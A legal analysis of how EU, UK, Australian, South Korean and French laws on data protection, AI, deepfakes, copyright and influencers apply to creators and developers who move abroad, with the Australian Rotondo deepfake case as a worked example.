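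1. In July 2023 the Polish authority asked him to identify the company responsible. He named one registered in Cyprus.
2. In January 2024 the Polish authority referred the case to Cyprus through the Internal Market Information System, which EU authorities use to exchange files. By 26 March the Cypriot authority had accepted the lead.
3. The Cypriot authority wrote to the company in April and again in July. The post office delivered both letters, but the company did not reply, and the phone number on file did not work.
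4. In December the Cypriot authority told the Polish one that it was having serious difficulties. The Polish authority asked the man for more contact details in February 2025, and he replied that month.
5. On 14 August 2025 the Cypriot authority proposed dismissing the complaint. The Polish authority agreed and closed the case on 30 September.

The case took more than twenty months from the referral, and little of that time seems to have been spent on difficult questions of law. The Polish authority had already taken about six months to refer the case after asking who the company was. Cyprus reported that it was stuck four and a half months after the second letter was delivered, and the draft decision came more than five months after the man replied.

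The Polish authority also closed the case for a strange reason. It concluded that nobody could establish the company's current address, although both letters had arrived at the one in the Cypriot register. The second letter had warned that the Cypriot authority could impose fines, but the decision mentions no fine. The man suggested contacting the company's secretary, who also ran a company in Poland, and asking the website's domain registrar. The Cypriot authority found no contact details for the secretary. The Polish authority refused to approach the registrar because it lacked the police's powers to find out who is behind a website.

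The procedure did let the man challenge the result in a Warsaw court rather than in Cyprus, because the authority that receives a complaint issues any decision to dismiss it.

### New deadlines from April 2027

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025) adds procedural rules for cross-border GDPR cases. It applies from 2 April 2027, to complaints lodged after that date, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025). The authority that receives a complaint will have six weeks to send it to the presumed lead authority. If authorities disagree about which authority should lead, they can take the dispute to the EDPB.

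The lead must then produce a draft decision within 12 months of confirming its competence in simple cases, and within 15 months in others. In exceptional cases, it can extend the 15-month limit once, by up to 12 months. In complex cases, it must also send the other authorities a summary of the main issues within the first three months, so they can object to the investigation's direction before it ends.

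Under these rules, the Polish authority would have had to refer the complaint several months earlier. Cyprus took almost 17 months to produce its draft, so it would have missed both ordinary deadlines. The man would also have had three to six weeks to respond to the reasons for dismissing his complaint, unless Cyprus had chosen the simple procedure, as a summary on the legal news site Mondaq explains.

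According to Arthur Cox, a step or decision taken after its deadline is still valid, but a court can consider the delay if a complainant argues that the authority failed to handle the complaint. Deadlines also do not force an unresponsive company to reply. None of the regulation's 37 article headings refers to a change of establishment, so the 2019 opinion will probably remain the main guide when a business moves during a case.

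### What national law still decides

The GDPR leaves some matters to the member states, so a case can change in substance when it moves between them. For example, the Garante ordered an information campaign using a power from Italy's own privacy code, which an Irish authority taking over the case would presumably not have.

A more important difference for creators is in national exemptions for free expression. Article 85 of the GDPR requires member states to create exemptions for journalism, academic work, art and literature where needed to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. Under Recital 153, when these exemptions differ between countries, the law of the member state to which the controller is subject should apply.

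If the man from Lyon moved his business to Dublin, he could therefore argue that Irish exemptions covered his new videos, even though the woman lives in Austria. The argument would hardly help him with a sexual deepfake, since freedom of expression does not seem to make an exemption necessary there. But it could decide a case about satirical deepfakes of politicians or a gossip channel. The recital is much harder to apply to a creator in Dubai, because the GDPR may cover someone who is not established in any member state.

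The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 sets a different rule, known as the country-of-origin rule. The member state where an online service is established generally regulates it, and other member states may not restrict it. This rule covers many national laws on online safety, but not questions that data-protection law governs.

Other member states can depart from the rule to protect interests such as public policy or public security. But in *Google Ireland*, a 2023 case about Austrian duties for online platforms, the Court of Justice held that a member state cannot impose general and abstract obligations on a whole category of services established elsewhere in the EU.

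France had required pornographic websites to check their users' ages. Two Czech companies, WebGroup Czech Republic and NKL Associates, challenged the decree behind the requirement, arguing that only Czech law should apply to them. On 16 June 2026 the court held that France may impose such checks on websites established in other member states under certain conditions. *Information society services* (2026), by the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises these conditions. The measure must be proportionate and must concern a particular service that actually harms or endangers the interest France wants to protect. Except in urgent cases, France must first ask the service's home state to act, then notify that state and the European Commission of its plans.

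The French measures appeared to meet several of these conditions, partly because France applied them through individual decisions addressed to particular websites. That seems to be the main difference from *Google Ireland*. France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, has to decide whether the measures meet all the conditions.

France can still apply its age checks to a creator who moves from Lyon to Prague, but it has to proceed against one website at a time and usually has to ask the Czech authorities first. The country-of-origin rule protects only services established in the EU, so if he moved to Dubai instead, EU law wouldn't require France to ask anyone before applying its age checks to him, though France would find it harder to make him comply.

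## Do AI rules follow a developer or a deepfake maker abroad?

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act can apply to both a developer and a deepfake maker who move abroad, in some cases where the GDPR would not. The GDPR covers a foreign business mainly when it targets or monitors people in the EU, while the AI Act can cover it because somebody in the EU uses its AI system's output, such as a text, an image or a prediction.

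Article 2(1) of the Act covers these groups, among others:

- Point (a) covers providers who place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or put a system into service in the EU, wherever they are based. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots.
- Point (b) covers deployers who are established or located in the EU.
- Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU, where the output of the AI system "is used in the Union".

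A developer who moves from Berlin to Dubai and keeps offering an image generator to German customers is still covered by Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, whether or not the customers pay. The developer may have to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, but the rules for the product stay the same.

Moving abroad matters more for deployers than for developers. A studio in Lyon that uses an American video generator falls under Article 2(1)(b) of the AI Act, which applies to deployers in the EU wherever the system comes from, as Pistillo notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026). If the studio moves to Dubai, the Act covers it as a deployer only if someone uses the output in the EU.

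Point (c) may also cover developers who never release their systems. Suppose an AI company moves its laboratory to Dubai but keeps some engineers in Paris, who work with the output of a system available only inside the company. Pistillo argues that this could count as using the output in the EU. He also considers whether the company places its system on the EU market, since the Act's definition includes supplying a system for use in the course of a commercial activity, but he doubts that internal use fits the natural meaning of "placing on the market". The argument from point (c) looks stronger because it doesn't need an unusual definition. It could still fail if the company built and used the system solely for scientific research, which the Act exempts.

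### "Is used" or "intended to be used"?

*Recital 22*, which the European Commission reprints on its AI Act website, explains that point (c) is meant to stop companies from avoiding the Act by outsourcing. Without point (c), a company in the EU could send data to a contractor abroad, have the contractor run a high-risk AI system (one that the Act regulates strictly), and get the results back. The Act wouldn't apply because the system itself would never enter the EU.

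However, the recital words the rule differently from the article. It says the Act should apply to foreign providers and deployers if the output "is intended to be used in the Union". *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024), which discusses a draft with the same two phrases, called the difference slight but material.

For example, suppose a developer in Dubai sells a voice-cloning tool only in the Gulf and turns away European customers. A customer clones a singer's voice for an advertisement and sends the recording to a radio station in Munich, which broadcasts it. The article's wording covers the developer because the station used the tool's output in the EU, but the recital's wording does not, because the developer never intended the output to be used there.

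In other cases, the recital's wording is the broader of the two. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, give the example of a credit score that a firm in Lagos produces and a European lender relies on. Both phrases cover the firm. But if the lender never opens the file, only the recital's wording does, because the firm intended the output for use in the EU but nobody used it.

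A court would start from the article, because a recital can help interpret an article but can't override it. Read literally, though, the article makes a provider's duties depend on what other people later do with the output. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) take a middle position. For foreign providers that have not put their system on the EU market, "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" later use should not be enough on its own to trigger those duties. The Dubai developer would therefore probably not be covered, although authorities could still treat the advertisement itself as breaking the rules.

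The Commission's test for foreign deployers is whether they foresee that the output will reach people in the EU and be used there. It gives posting a deepfake on the "globally accessible internet" as an example. This could cover a professional comedian in Dubai who posts a deepfake for his local audience, because he knows that Europeans can open it, even if he doesn't care whether they do. Mere accessibility from the EU is therefore nearly enough under the Commission's view of the AI Act, though it is not enough for a website under the GDPR's offering test. Kastlová objects that the GDPR can apply without any substantial effect in the EU, and this objection seems stronger against the AI Act.

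It is also unclear whether watching a video counts as using it, since a viewer doesn't act on a video the way a lender acts on a credit score. The Commission seems to think distributing a deepfake to an audience in the EU is enough, which makes sense for a labelling rule because the label protects viewers. But its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the point. Okoro and Radeljić also list the meaning of "used" among the questions that still need careful interpretation.

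### The duty to label deepfakes

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear real. Viewers must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools, no later than when they first encounter the content. Providers must separately put a machine-readable mark in what their systems produce, but a deployer can't rely on that mark as the disclosure.

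If a work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, the deployer must still disclose the deepfake but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission adds that the deployer must respect other people's rights, including data-protection rights.

The Commission interprets "existing" broadly enough to include a realistic person who could plausibly exist. According to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*, the European Advertising Standards Alliance, which represents the industry's self-regulatory bodies, regretted that the guidelines tended to stretch the concept of a deepfake beyond the Act's wording. If the Alliance had this passage in mind, it has a point, since someone who could exist is not an existing person in ordinary language. The woman in Vienna exists, so her case doesn't depend on the broader interpretation.

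Another part of the guidelines could matter more to her, because content may not count as a deepfake if the audience the deployer intends and can reasonably foresee doesn't expect it to be authentic. A website that openly sells AI fakes to subscribers could argue that it needs no label. She wouldn't lose much if that argument succeeded, because a label is meant to stop viewers from being deceived and wouldn't remove the sexual video of her.

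### Private deepfakes

The Act places no duties on individuals who use AI for a "purely personal non-professional activity". The European Commission treats an activity as professional if someone regularly earns money from it, or if it is part of their business, job or freelance work. The Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, confirms that people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media are exempt.

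The GDPR differs from the AI Act here because the *Lindqvist* ruling took open publication out of the GDPR's household exemption. A student who posts a deepfake of a teacher on a public account may have to comply with the GDPR but doesn't have to label the video under the AI Act. The tool's provider must still mark it.

The exemption also seems to limit the new ban on sexual deepfakes. The ban on using AI to make them applies to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use. A man who makes a sexual deepfake of his former partner out of spite, and earns nothing from it, would probably not break the AI Act, no matter how many people saw it. He may well commit a crime under national law, which the ban does not change.

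### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It did not change the duty to label deepfakes or the date that duty starts, but it added the ban and postponed several other rules.

| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | Providers | 2 August 2025, with more time for older models |
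| Visible or audible labels on deepfakes | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes without consent | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
| Most duties for high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

Some recent publications, including Okoro and Radeljić's study, still list the old dates for high-risk systems. A coalition of civil-society groups, including Amnesty International and European Digital Rights, complained that the Omnibus "delays key protections", Net Influencer reported.

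The ban covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A separate ban on child sexual abuse material applies from the same date.

A deployer breaks the ban on sexual deepfakes only by using an AI system to make them intentionally, so accidental results don't count. A deployer who tricks a lawful tool into making them still breaks the ban.

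A provider must not offer a system intended for making this material. It also must not offer one that foreseeably and repeatably makes it without significant technical changes, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. These could include removing certain training data, refusing requests and filtering the results. Releasing a system under an open-source licence does not avoid the ban or the duties to label and mark content.

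### The man from Lyon, before and after he leaves

The man made videos for a living, so while he lived in Lyon he was a deployer located in the EU. If he made the sexual video there before 2 August 2026, he doesn't have to label it. If he made it between that date and 1 December, he had to label it unless he could show that his audience expected a fake. From 2 December, the AI Act forbids him to make it without the woman's explicit consent.

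The AI Act's ban covers offering and using an AI system, with no mention of publishing the results. A video that he finished on 1 December therefore seems to fall outside the ban, even if he sells it for years. The GDPR, by contrast, can cover a video for as long as it stays online.

In the invented case, he made the video after moving to Dubai. If he did so after 2 December 2026, the ban applies to him, provided someone uses the output in the EU. If he sells the video to a subscriber in Graz, he directs its distribution into the EU, which should be enough on the Commission's approach. The Commission wrote its guidelines only for the transparency duties, but the same words in Article 2 decide whether the ban applies, and it would be odd to read them differently for the ban.

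The AI Act is better for the woman than the GDPR on this point. Under the GDPR's offering test, it is disputed whether having customers in the EU makes the law apply to a video of someone else. The AI Act doesn't require the customer to be the person in the video.

If all his subscribers live in Texas and only they can see the video, he has a better defence. Her home in Vienna probably doesn't change this. Article 2(1) lists "affected persons that are located in the Union", which seems to give people like her rights under the Act without extending its duties to everyone who harms them.

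A subscriber in Texas might still copy the video to a public forum that Austrians can open. According to the European Commission, the Act does not bind foreign deployers whose content reaches the EU through channels that are "unforeseeable and outside their control". The deepfake maker doesn't control the forum, but he could hardly call the reposting of a sexual video unforeseeable. The exemption requires both conditions, so an authority could argue that the Act covers him.

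She can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces most of these rules. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover for a missing label, and €35 million or 7 per cent for breaking a ban. Large companies face the higher of the two amounts, and small businesses the lower. If he counts as a small business and takes in €200,000 a year, he risks at most €6,000 for the missing label and €14,000 for the banned video. Member states may add other penalties, including criminal ones.

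The company that made his AI system may be a better target. If it offers the system in the EU, point (a) covers it wherever it is based, and it breaks the ban if it intended the system for such videos or failed to include adequate safeguards. If the company built the system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office will usually supervise it. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can demand information, order access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. It can also search the company's business premises, but only those in the EU.

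If the company doesn't offer its system in the EU, the result again depends on point (c). A company that sells a general video editor only in the Gulf could plausibly argue that it didn't foresee his sales to Graz. That argument would be much harder to make for a company that advertises a "nudification" app to people who sell videos worldwide.

### Does training a model abroad avoid copyright law?

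Developers usually copy huge numbers of texts or images to train a model, many of them under copyright. Copyright law is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying happens normally applies. A developer could therefore try to avoid European copyright law by training a model elsewhere and then selling it in Europe.

The AI Act is meant to stop providers of general-purpose models from gaining an advantage in the EU by following lower copyright standards elsewhere. Article 53 requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, they must respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. According to Recital 106, this duty applies to every provider who places such a model on the EU market, "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training take place.

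The recital's effect is uncertain. On a strong reading, a developer who trains a model in Texas must honour European opt-outs as if the copying had happened in Paris. On a weak reading, the developer only needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which doesn't cover copying in Texas. The weak reading fits the territorial nature of copyright and the principle that a recital can't create a duty that the article lacks. But it would give Article 53 little effect on models trained outside the EU, although the Act expressly covers foreign providers. The strong reading seems closer to what the lawmakers wanted.

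Even on the strong reading, Article 53 sets a condition for selling a model in the EU, and the AI Office enforces that condition. The article doesn't turn copying in Texas into an infringement of French copyright, so a photographer in Lyon could not use it to claim damages. A developer who leaves the EU and stops offering the model there would no longer have to meet the condition.

The UK is outside the AI Act, but a British case shows how much the place of training can matter. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty sued Stability, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, alleging that it had used millions of Getty's photographs for training. Getty dropped its claim about the training during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. Stability's London base was not enough to support the claim, since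 UK copyright law depends on where the copying happens.

Getty also argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy". UK law forbids importing and dealing in such copies in certain circumstances, and an imported article can count as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Had this argument succeeded, developers could not have avoided UK copyright law simply by training a model abroad and then importing it.

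In November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's argument that the model was an infringing copy, because it neither stored nor reproduced Getty's photographs. The photographs had only influenced the numbers that make up the model. She did accept that an "article" could be intangible, such as software. Getty won only narrow trade mark claims about watermarks that appeared in some generated images. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", so her ruling may not be final.

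The GDPR's establishment test depends on where the business is, not where its servers are. Under UK copyright law, by contrast, Getty could not pursue Stability for training that took place outside the UK, even though Stability's business was in London. A developer that trains its models abroad may therefore avoid UK copyright law but still be subject to the GDPR unless it also moves its business.

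### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a simpler territorial rule. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. The rule resembles the effects doctrine but does not require the effect to be substantial. The developer also does not have to target Korea or intend anyone there to use the output.

The Act's duties are narrower than its reach. They fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. Among other things, these businesses must make clear that realistic AI-generated images, sound and video are artificial. Someone who only uses another company's tool is a user, not an AI business. If the man in Dubai sold his videos to subscribers in Seoul, the Act probably would not cover him, but it could cover the company behind his AI system if that company had Korean users.

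The territorial rule also refers to "users", so it may not help a Korean woman who appears in a deepfake made abroad. If she has never used the AI service, her lawyer would have to show an effect on the Korean market or on other users. She would be in a similar position to the woman in Vienna under the narrow reading of the GDPR's offering test.

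## How do other countries' laws reach creators who leave?

Australian, British and French laws on harmful online content rely on different links to the country than South Korea's AI law does, and a creator who emigrates can break some of these links but not others. The table compares rules from Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021*, the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* and *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and France's influencer law (*Loi no 2023-451 du 9 juin 2023*).

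| Rule | Connecting factor | After the creator moves abroad for good |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: no intimate images without consent | The creator's home | Breaks |
| Australia: the same rule | The home of the person shown | Survives |
| UK: no harmful false messages or threats | An individual's habitual residence | Breaks |
| UK: the same rule | A company's place of incorporation | Survives, even if the staff move |
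| UK: no making or supplying of "nudify" tools | British nationality, or incorporation in the UK | Survives |
| France: limits on what influencers may promote | Apparently a French audience, with an exemption for influencers based elsewhere in Europe | Survives a move to Dubai, but usually not a move to Brussels |
| France: influencers must buy insurance in the EU | A French audience and a base outside Europe | Begins with the move |

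### Australia protects people who live there

Section 75 of Australia's Online Safety Act forbids users of websites and social media to post, or threaten to post, an intimate image of someone without that person's consent. It applies if either the poster or the person in the image ordinarily lives in Australia. It also covers sexual deepfakes, because an image counts even if it only appears to show the person. Section 23 extends the whole Act to things people do outside Australia (AustLII, *Online Safety Act 2021*, 2021).

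If the woman in the invented case lived in Melbourne instead of Vienna, Australian law would cover the man in Dubai without most of the arguments that European law requires. She would not have to show that he had subscribers in her country, that he monitored her, or that anyone there "used" the video.

However, she could lose this protection if she moved abroad herself. The section depends on where the person shown "is" ordinarily resident, so if she emigrated to Vienna, it would seem not to cover anything he posted afterwards. The Act also exempts an internet service if none of its material is accessible to users in Australia, so a deepfake site that blocked all users in Australia might escape the section even if it hosted many pictures of Australians.

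### Twelve images and a removal notice

Anthony Rotondo, whose reply to the Australian regulator opened this account, ordinarily lived in the Philippines. He found photographs of people online, uploaded them to a web page that produces nude or half-nude images, and posted the results on a website for deepfakes. Between 15 November 2022 and 27 May 2023 he posted 12 of these images, showing six public figures who lived in Australia. eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* describes them as high-profile women.

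He had posted six of the images by 5 May 2023, when eSafety, the regulator, emailed him a removal notice and a remedial direction. The notice required him to take all reasonable steps to get two of the images off the website. The direction required him to delete his own images of the same two people within 24 hours, post no more of them, and confirm in writing what he had done. He ended his reply that evening with "Get an arrest warrant if you think you are right."

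Over the next three weeks he posted the other six images. He later admitted that some were retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice. On 23 May eSafety sent him two infringement notices, which work like on-the-spot fines, for A$3,300 each. He never paid them. He asked whether eSafety had the right person and an Australian address for him, then sent a link to his four latest deepfakes and asked if that was the profile it meant.

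### The holiday

Rotondo landed in Brisbane on 10 October 2023, apparently in part to watch a car race on the Gold Coast at the end of the month. The Australian Federal Police told eSafety he had arrived, and eSafety sued him on 19 October. The next day, without hearing from Rotondo, Justice Thomas ordered him to have nine of the images removed and to post no more intimate images of anyone. He also ordered Rotondo to keep the court papers confidential, because they named the people he had depicted.

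eSafety served the orders by email on 25 October. Rotondo replied the next morning, with copies to 49 other addresses, some of which appeared to belong to news organisations. He attached the confidential papers, including the list of names, and deepfakes of several other people, at least one of whom lived in Australia. The images stayed on the website.

On 27 October eSafety applied for a warrant to arrest Rotondo for contempt of court, which means disobeying the judge's orders. A court can issue such a warrant only if the person is likely to leave the country. In *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 2)* (2023), Justice Rangiah of the Federal Court of Australia found that Rotondo would probably go back to the Philippines to avoid the consequences. The judge thought Rotondo's email in May showed that he knew how difficult it would be to take action against him there. The judge issued the warrant.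 The same day, Queensland police arrested Rotondo on unrelated state criminal charges, and he remained in custody on those charges.

About a week later he gave eSafety his consent and login details, and its investigators took down all 12 images. The first two had been online for almost a year.

On 6 December Justice Derrington fined Rotondo A$25,000 for contempt in *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 3)* (2023). The fine was made up of A$5,000 for leaving the images online, A$10,000 for sending out a new deepfake and A$10,000 for circulating the court papers. The judge suspected that only the responsible behaviour of many of the news organisations had kept the names from spreading widely.

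### The A$343,500 penalty

The main case took almost two more years. Rotondo, who had no lawyer, admitted the violations in a statement of agreed facts in January 2025. He still argued that they were not serious, because the images were not defamatory and he had put them on a pornography site, not on social media. Justice Longbottom rejected both points, because the Act is about sharing the images without consent and the maximum penalty is the same on either kind of service.

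In September 2025 she ordered him to pay A$343,500, plus costs. According to eSafety, it was the first case to seek a civil penalty under the Act.

| Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Five images posted in November and December 2022 | A$15,000 each |
| One image posted in March 2023 | A$18,500 |
| Six images posted after the removal notice | A$35,000 each |
| Ignoring the removal notice | A$20,000 |
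| Ignoring the remedial direction | A$20,000 |

The Act allowed a far larger penalty because each day on which he ignored the notice or the direction was a separate violation. The theoretical maximum for those two items alone was over A$52 million. eSafety asked for A$400,000 to A$450,000 in total, after discounts for his cooperation and for the overall size of the penalty. An independent lawyer the court had appointed to assist it warned that even this might be oppressive, depending on his finances.

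Rotondo told the judge that he had no money and could not pay anything. He gave no evidence of this, but she accepted that he was not well-resourced. So it is uncertain how much of the penalty Australia will ever collect, even though the case went about as well for the regulator as a case against someone from abroad can.

### What his return changed

It is easy to say that the law caught up with Rotondo when he came back to Australia. The dates suggest something narrower.

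| | While he was abroad | In Australia, before his arrest | After his arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official action | Removal notice, remedial direction, two infringement notices | Lawsuit and court orders | Contempt fines, then the civil penalty |
| His response | Refused, and posted six more images | Disobeyed, and circulated the names and new deepfakes | Handed over his login details and admitted the violations |
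| The 12 images | All online by the end of May | All online | All removed |

While he was abroad, the law did not get any images removed or collect any money. It may even have done some harm, since he posted some of the later images in retaliation. But the notices later increased his penalty. He had been told explicitly in them that his conduct was illegal, so Justice Longbottom could treat the later images as deliberate defiance and penalise each of them about twice as heavily. A$250,000 of the final total was for conduct after the notice. A creator who might one day return therefore risks a larger penalty by ignoring a notice.

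Rotondo's presence in Australia wasn't enough to get the images removed either. He had the court's orders for two days before his arrest, and his response to them made matters worse for the people in the pictures. He cooperated only once he was in custody. Justice Derrington concluded that he would probably have been less accommodating if he had been free, and perhaps in another country. He was arrested on unrelated charges, but a judge had issued the contempt warrant the same day, so police could have arrested him anyway if they had found him before he flew home. eSafety was therefore lucky mainly because he had come to Australia on holiday.

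Justice Longbottom accepted that the images would probably never have come down without the creator's cooperation. That may be slightly too strong, because the website has since shut down and the images would presumably have disappeared with it. The case also does not show that a regulator always needs the creator's help. eSafety says it removed over 85 per cent of the image-based abuse material it dealt with in its last financial year, and it almost certainly did not have login details for all of it.

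It is harder to judge whether the case will deter others. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who gave expert evidence, thought that people may be deterred if they know that this conduct is unlawful and that punishment is likely. People with family in Australia or other reasons to visit now have a reason to take a removal notice seriously, but someone who has never been there and does not plan to go could fairly conclude that punishment is unlikely.

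### Ghana and Kenya

In the case ISS Africa described, a man is accused of secretly filming women in Ghana and Kenya. If the allegations are true, he did the filming inside the two countries, so each can apply its criminal law to the filming that took place there without extending that law abroad, even after he leaves. Their legal position is stronger than Australia's was against Rotondo, whose only link with the country was the people in his images.

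In practice it may be a weaker one. If the man, who is reportedly Russian, is in Russia, no treaty obliges Russia to hand him over, and many states refuse to extradite their own citizens in any case. Ghana and Kenya could still hope to have him arrested in a third country that has an extradition treaty with one of them. Australia's regulator benefited because the man in its case wanted to come back for a car race, but someone accused of a serious crime in a country he only visited has little reason to go back.

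If he sold or shared the footage after he left, prosecutors may need a law that extends to conduct abroad, as section 75 does. The same law could therefore cover only one part of the alleged conduct, the filming or the selling and sharing, just as the GDPR can cover a video's first months online and not the later ones.

### The UK: residence for messages

British law uses both residence and nationality, and so gives two different answers to the question of whether a creator can leave it behind.

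The UK's Online Safety Act makes it an offence to send a message that the sender knows to be false, without a reasonable excuse and with the intention of causing its likely audience non-trivial psychological or physical harm. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, the penalty is up to six months in prison, a fine, or both, and recognised news publishers are exempt. A deepfake that someone posts to humiliate a former colleague could qualify if it presents false information as true and the sender intended that kind of harm. Other offences in the Act cover threats and encouraging serious self-harm.

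Section 185 extends these offences to acts outside the UK, but only for individuals habitually resident in the UK and for companies and other bodies formed under UK law. For the false-message and threat offences, residence or incorporation in Scotland is not enough.

An Englishwoman who sends such a message during a two-week trip to Dubai is therefore still covered. She is not covered if she has settled there, even if the person she wants to hurt lives in Leeds. Prosecutors could try to argue that part of the act took place in England, where the victim read the message, but section 185 would not help them. The Act does not define when habitual residence ends for the purposes of this section, so people who keep a house in England and spend the winter in Dubai will be hard to classify.

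Companies cannot leave the law's reach as easily as individuals can. A firm incorporated in London that sends its whole staff to Dubai is still a UK company, and section 185 still covers it. To break the link, the owners would have to carry on the business through a company formed outside the UK, which is not difficult but takes more than moving abroad.

Whether section 185 applies does not depend on where the victim lives, so for someone who has emigrated it is almost the reverse of the Australian rule. Rotondo would have been outside its scope from the start unless he was habitually resident in the UK.

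### The UK: nationality for "nudify" tools

In September 2025 eSafety announced that it had formally warned a UK-based company over two websites that make nude images with AI and are among the most visited of their kind in the world. The sites let users upload photographs of real people, including children. They had about 100,000 visitors a month from Australia, and eSafety had identified them as a source of deepfakes of pupils at Australian schools. eSafety said the company had broken an industry standard under the Australian Act and the warning was only the first step.

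Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the UK's Crime and Policing Act has made it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply anything, including programs and online services, for use in generating fake intimate images of people. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the tool was for that use, so a general video editor should normally be safe. Developers have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to stop people from using the tool on others without consent. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

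For conduct abroad, the offence relies on section 72 of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, which treats people differently according to their connection with the UK:

- British nationals commit the offence anywhere in the world, even if the country they are in allows what they do. The 2026 Act treats companies formed under UK law in the same way.
- Foreigners who live in the UK commit it abroad only if their act is also a crime in the country where they do it.
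- People who were neither British nor resident in the UK at the time can still face charges if they have become either by the time the case starts. Again, the act must have been a crime where they did it.

A British developer who moves from Manchester to Dubai and sells a nudify app there still commits a crime under English law, even though the move would free her from section 185. This is true even if she has no British customers and none of the app's victims live in the UK. Because offering the tool is enough, the law also covers an app she finished years ago for as long as she keeps it on sale.

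A French developer who moves from Lyon to Dubai and does the same has no such link with the UK, although prosecutors could again argue that an offer to customers in England is an act in England. However, this rule can also apply to people who arrive in the UK, whereas almost every other rule in this field concerns people who leave. If he later took a job in London, he could be charged over what he sold in Dubai, provided it was a crime there. The court presumes that it was unless the defence contests this in time.

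Someone who uses such a tool may face less legal risk than the person who built it. Schedule 13 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* would add some intimate-image offences to the list that section 72 covers, but this part of the Schedule had not come into force by July 2026. The additions include sharing an intimate image (including a deepfake) to humiliate someone or for sexual gratification, and threatening to share one. They leave out creating a sexual deepfake and the basic offence of sharing an intimate image without consent, which requires no particular motive.

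Suppose the man from Lyon were British. Once Schedule 13 is in force, selling the video from Dubai would probably be a crime under English law, because he shares it for his subscribers' sexual gratification. Schedule 13 would not also criminalise making the video. Sharing probably causes most of the harm, and a country that punishes its citizens for what they do abroad has reason to keep the list of such offences short, but the distinction still seems odd. A rule based on nationality also binds emigrants to a second set of laws for life, unless they give up their citizenship.

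Parliament has also passed a replacement for the self-harm offence that section 185 covers. Section 136 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will repeal the old offence, but the repeal had not taken effect by August 2026.

### French influencers in Dubai

France's 2023 law applies to people and firms who are paid to use their fame with an audience to promote goods, services or causes online. It forbids them to promote several things:

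- cosmetic procedures and surgery, which an amendment in 2024 narrowed to those that may involve health risks;
- products and methods that they present as a substitute for medical treatment;
- nicotine products;
- certain financial products, including many crypto-assets;
- subscriptions to sports-betting tips.

Influencers may advertise gambling only on platforms that can keep the ads from minors. Article 5 also requires them to label content that includes an AI-generated face or figure with the words "Images virtuelles" or something equivalent. This duty applies whether or not the face belongs to a real person, so it avoids the dispute about "existing persons" under the EU's AI Act. Breaking it can lead to up to a year in prison and a fine of €4,500. Under the original law, breaking one of the promotion bans could lead to two years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Courts can also ban offenders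 from working as influencers, temporarily or permanently.

The law is strictest with influencers who live outside Europe. Its present structure comes from an amendment, the *Ordonnance no 2024-978 du 6 novembre 2024* (2024), which treats influencers differently depending on where they are based.

| Influencer's base | Promotion bans and image labels | Insurance from an EU insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon | Yes | No |
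| Brussels | No, unless France follows a special procedure for that influencer | No |
| Geneva | Apparently yes | No |
| Dubai | Apparently yes | Yes, if any of the activity is aimed at people in France |

The row for Brussels follows from the EU's country-of-origin rule, which the original law did not take into account. The amendment exempts influencers established elsewhere in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). France can still apply the bans to them, but only case by case, through a procedure like the one for its age checks on foreign websites. Switzerland is outside the Area, but the law excuses influencers based there from buying the insurance. An influencer in Geneva is therefore subject to the bans but not to the duties meant to make them effective.

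The bans and labelling rules apparently apply outside Europe. This is not stated in the articles that contain them, but the rest of the law implies it. An exemption for Belgium would be unnecessary if the law covered only people in France. Influencers based outside Europe who target a French audience must also appoint a representative in the EU, whose tasks include answering official requests about compliance with the law.

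An influencer who leaves Lyon to escape the French bans would be in a better legal position in Brussels than in Dubai. In practice, Dubai may be the safer choice, because EU law requires Belgium to cooperate with France and Belgium has its own consumer-protection rules, while a French judgment has no direct force in the United Arab Emirates.

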